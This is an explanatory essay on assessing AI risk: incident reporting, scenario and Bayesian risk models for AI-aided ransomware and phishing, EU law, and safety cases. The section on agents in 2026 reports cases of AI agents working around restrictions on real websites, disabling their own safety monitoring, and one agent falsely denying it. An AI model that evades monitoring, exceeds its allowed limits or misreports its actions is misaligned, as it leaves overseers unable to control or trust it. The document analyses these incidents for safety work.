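Accidents are too rare to show whether most safeguards still work, but cases where a safeguard prevents one are more common. On the robot's assumed figures, the network wrongly accepts a look-alike once in 100,000 deliveries, so the lock should have to stop such a delivery about once every five years. The chance of two or more in the same year would be only about 2 per cent, so two confirmed cases in a year would be a good reason to reopen the assessment, even if nobody had been hurt.

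The operator would have to keep the images and have someone review them to separate these cases from refusals with harmless causes, such as a recipient's flat battery. Without that review, a growing number of wrong acceptances could look like a problem with the recipients' devices.

A central reporting system can connect incidents that look isolated to each operator. The House draft proposed one for the Department of Defense. It would cover events in which an AI system caused unintended harm, acted outside approved limits, performed much worse than it should have, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last category would include the deliveries that the lock stopped, if the robots' operators reported them.

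An official would sort each report by whether it needed a response locally, from the program, or from the whole department. For the most serious reports, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any mitigations were in place before it kept using the system. The official would also look for recurring failures and issue alerts, and Congress would get a report every year from 2027 to 2031.

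The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), noted that no federal program monitored AI incidents comprehensively, but found the draft vague about who would have to report. The draft also gives limited protection to those who report. The department could not punish a contractor "on the basis of that report alone", but it might still be able to act on other evidence of the same failure. Contractors might then hesitate to share unfinished models with the government.

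The draft has two weaknesses as a source of evidence for risk assessments. It requires the department to confirm only that mitigations "have been implemented", not that they work. Like CORTEX, it also counts reports without collecting data on how much people used each system, so an assessor could use the reports to find hazards but not to estimate their likelihood.

The full House Armed Services Committee approved the bill, including the program, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed it by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to open debate on the annual defence bill because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the overall level of spending. Vincent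 (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that senators from both parties introduced a separate bill in October that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

The defence bill had still not become law in early December. Some lawmakers feared that it would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that negotiators were still working on the text, which Thune said they might publish that weekend. It was unclear whether the final version would include the incident program.

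## Assessing general-purpose models and agents

An assessor of the delivery robot knows what it is for, and so knows to ask about rain, look-alikes and bystanders. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single intended use. Customers may use it to write software, advise patients or plan deliveries. Some connect it to tools such as a web browser, which turns it into an agent that can carry out a long task by itself.

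A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so there is no defined operating domain to limit the list of hazards. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify and bound the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that nobody can do this for the most advanced AI systems. There is also little record of past failures, and much of it concerns models that developers have since replaced.

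The usual standards do not fill these gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address systems with a narrow task. They start from the system's intended use.

### Restoring an operating domain

One approach is to assess a model only for an intended use. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that safety engineers should not try. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. She proposes a separate assessment for each application, building on MIL-STD-882E.

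The assessor first describes the operating domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise or spread, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. The assessor then looks for hazards within that description and rates each by probability and severity.

Suppose the robots' operator uses a general-purpose model to answer recipients' messages and rebook missed deliveries. An assessor using the headings would consider recipients who write in another language, the dispatch manager who approves changes, and the one-time codes that open the lock. This list is manageable, but a hospital using the same model to book appointments would need a different one.

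The proposal works less well for the company that sells the model. One of the 17 application areas in Khlaaf's taxonomy is all of human health, which includes tasks as different as booking an appointment and suggesting a dose. The company may not know which of these tasks its customers use the model for, and customers rarely know much about how the company trained it.

Criminals will also use models outside their operating domains. A developer can exclude hacking from a model's intended uses, but somebody may use it for hacking anyway. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want assessments to cover foreseeable misuse, though they find the methods for anticipating it immature. A model's capabilities depend partly on the prompt and on the tools that users connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

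### What agents did in 2026

Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is misusing them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

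By the middle of that month, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune. ABC News then reported the company's account of two more cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

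These failures differ from a network mistaking a passer-by for the recipient, because an agent that gets around a restriction may still finish its task correctly. A test that scores only completed tasks would count that run as a success. Khlaaf had warned against defining safety as whether a system does what its designers intend, because a system can cause harm while pursuing a reasonable goal. STPA examines commands as well as broken parts, so it would at least prompt an analyst to ask what happens if the agent sends a command it should not.

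The robots' operator could face a similar problem. An agent told to clear a backlog of missed deliveries might replace a recipient's expired code and send the new one to the wrong device. The operator could prevent this by making the agent unable to issue codes. Anthropic's suspension of internet access was the same kind of measure, since it did not depend on the model stopping on its own. A customer who buys an agent to work on the web cannot cut off its internet access.

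The disclosures are good evidence that such failures happen but, like other counts of incidents, they do not show how often.

### A risk model for ransomware

AI companies have mostly relied on tests of what a model can do. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards or restricts access. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed these thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that most were yes-or-no tests with vague terms such as "meaningful" and "significant".

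*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that a capability is a source of risk and not the risk itself. An assessor cannot learn from a test score who would attack whom, or what the damage would be. The paper recommends describing each path from hazard to harm as a scenario and estimating its likelihood and severity.

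An overlapping team tried this on nine kinds of cyber attack. In one scenario from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, groups of about ten experienced criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. The model multiplies four factors:

harm per year = number of groups × attacks per group × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

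The first version describes attackers who get no significant help from AI. A specialist reviewed its figures, which come from sources such as police agencies, security companies and case studies. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds. The table gives estimates for four of the stages.

| Stage | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from one computer to the rest of the network | 65% | 50–80% |
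| Collect confidential files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malicious software from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Encrypt the files and prevent recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

These four probabilities multiply to about 42 per cent. The overall chance is 6.4 per cent, so the other stages, including getting into the network, must together succeed about 15 per cent of the time.

To estimate the harm, Murray and colleagues assume that 30 per cent of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which averages $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. With 10 groups making 200 attacks each, there are 128 successful attacks a year, which cost $102 million in total at about $0.8 million each.

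As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransoms from these 100 criminals to an estimated 3,000 people in the business. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. The check is useful but limited, because half as many attacks with twice the chance of success would have given the same total.

### Dependence between stages

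As with layered safeguards, the probability of passing each stage of an attack has to be estimated given that the attack passed the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all companies have weak defences. An attacker passes each stage 80 per cent of the time at those companies and 20 per cent of the time at the others. The average for each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the five averages gives a 3 per cent chance of success. The true figure is about 16 per cent, because an attacker who passes the first stage is probably attacking a company with weak defences.

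Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate the probability of passing each stage given success at the previous one. This deals with the problem if the experts can make that adjustment in their heads, which is difficult. Some stages, such as spreading through a network, may also happen several times in one attack, so the experts have to combine all the attempts into a single probability.

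### Experts in place of failure data

The second version of the model adds AI. There are no records of how much a given AI model helps such groups, so the researchers asked experts to infer it from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The experts imagined that attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimated each factor again.

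Nine of the 43 invited specialists took part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed the results and revised their estimates. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The researchers consulted the specialists on only one of the nine scenarios, but used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts on all nine.

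To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to build a distribution of annual harm. Each set of values comes from a single expert because somebody who expects more attackers may also expect more damage.

The simulated experts put the number of attacking groups, given the best AI of autumn 2025, between about 4 and 58 (the 5th and 95th percentiles). If every other factor stayed at its original value, that range would put annual harm between $38 million and $592 million. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large. Their estimates of probabilities agreed well, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower.

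In two of the nine scenarios, including espionage by the most capable states, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which excluded some of the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The reduction from narrower ranges comes from the method and is not evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful.

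Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their estimate leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers could get around every safeguard on the AI. AI models have also improved greatly since autumn 2025. The structure of the estimate is more useful than the total because it shows where better data would help. The range for collecting files, 75 to 95 per cent, changes the total by a factor of less than 1.3, whereas the range for the number of groups changes it by a factor of nearly 16.

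### A Bayesian network for phishing

The ransomware model is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose larger networks and sketch one for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or get into a system.

The inputs can include capability tests, attempts to defeat an AI's safeguards, reports on what attackers are doing, historical data, studies of employees and expert opinion. In the sketch, nodes such as the AI's language ability and the company's email filtering lead to one output, the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. A fuller network could output the probability of each overall risk level (low, medium, high or intolerable). The researchers use the sketch only as an illustration,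 not to estimate a real risk.

In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of people clicked a link in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Messages from human experts had about the same click rate as the AI system's. An AI model also detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages without any false alarms.

Suppose half of all companies use a filter that good, and people click on the messages it misses as often as on any others. The chance of a click is 54 per cent without the filter and about 1.5 per cent with it, so the average is 28 per cent. If 90 per cent of companies used the filter, the average would fall to 7 per cent. Tests of the attackers' AI could not reveal this difference, because the AI would be the same in both cases.

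An analyst can also work backwards. In the first case, if somebody has clicked, the chance that the company had no filter is about 97 per cent. That would help an official decide whether to spend money on filters or something else. But the messages that get past a filter may also be the ones most likely to fool people, in which case these figures overstate the filter's protection.

### How far such models can go

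Touzet and colleagues base their case on a comparison of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They think risk modelling is part of the reason nuclear power and aviation became so much safer. This is plausible, but those two industries also had components with measurable failure rates, and they improved their designs, training and investigations over the same decades.

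The size of Bayesian networks is one obstacle to copying them. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a node with ten needs 1,024. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues lists two limits on Bayesian networks, the computation they require and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts.

The list of possible failures is unbounded, which is a harder problem for scenario models. Even an excellent model of ransomware may have no branch for an agent that weakens its own monitoring. Adding up the modelled scenarios therefore gives only the risk from those scenarios, not the total risk from the AI. Murray and colleagues accept that their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack. Scenario models are probably most useful for crimes that already happen, where AI changes known quantities, and least useful for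 unexpected behaviour by agents.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess risk. It uses the usual definition of risk, but the harms include damage to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Gasiola and colleagues divide AI systems under the Act into three groups: illegal uses, high-risk systems that must meet a set of requirements, and systems with no mandatory requirements.

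The group depends largely on the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. A system can be high-risk because it falls under existing product safety law or its use is on a list. If its use is listed, the provider can still avoid the classification by judging that the system poses no significant risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to identify the risks and reduce what remains to an acceptable level. Gasiola and colleagues found that the European Commission had not presented a particular method for the calculation.

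General-purpose models have no single purpose to classify, and the most advanced of them have separate obligations. A code of practice calls on its signatories to model and estimate "systemic" risks. Under Measure 3.3, they should use "state of the art" methods, but the measure does not define these, and the workshop paper reports no consensus on what they are. Two companies could therefore follow the code and produce results that can't be compared.

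They could even start from the same data, because the answer depends on which event they count, as it did with the robots' deliveries. In the ransomware model, one attack has a 6.4 per cent chance of success. But if there were a million companies of the right size, a particular company would have only about a one in 7,800 chance of becoming a victim in a given year.

Those figures describe crime without AI, so a developer would reasonably want to count only the harm its model adds. That amount depends on what the model is compared with. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on thresholds, warn against comparing each model only with earlier AI. If every release raised the risk by 20 per cent over the one before, five releases would multiply it by about 2.5, although no single release would look alarming.

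### Safety cases

The main alternative to a score is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that carmakers are expected to build under PAS 8800. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

A developer might claim that an agent cannot harm outside websites during internal tests. The argument could rest on the claims that the test machines have no internet connection and that a monitor stops any attempt to create one. Engineers can support the first claim by inspecting the network and trying to break out of it. An advantage over a scenario model is that, if this barrier holds, nobody has to predict what the agent would do online.

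The second claim is weaker because OpenAI's two incidents from October show that an agent may be able to interfere with its monitor. The safety case would also need evidence that this agent cannot. A reviewer who knew about those incidents would ask for that evidence, but one who had only the developer's own argument might not.

A model sold to the public may lack any barrier as strong as having no internet connection. The safety argument then has to rely on safeguards that stop most misuse, and a reviewer needs to know how much harm would still occur. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases are not designed to search for every scenario or estimate its likelihood, and recommend using risk models to supply that part of the evidence.

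Suppose a risk model estimates that an AI without safeguards would add $100 million a year to the harm from ransomware, and tests show that the safeguards stop 95 per cent of attackers. The remaining harm may be much more than $5 million a year, because the 5 per cent of attackers who get through are probably the most skilled and persistent.

Somebody also has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. They leave policymakers to choose that limit.
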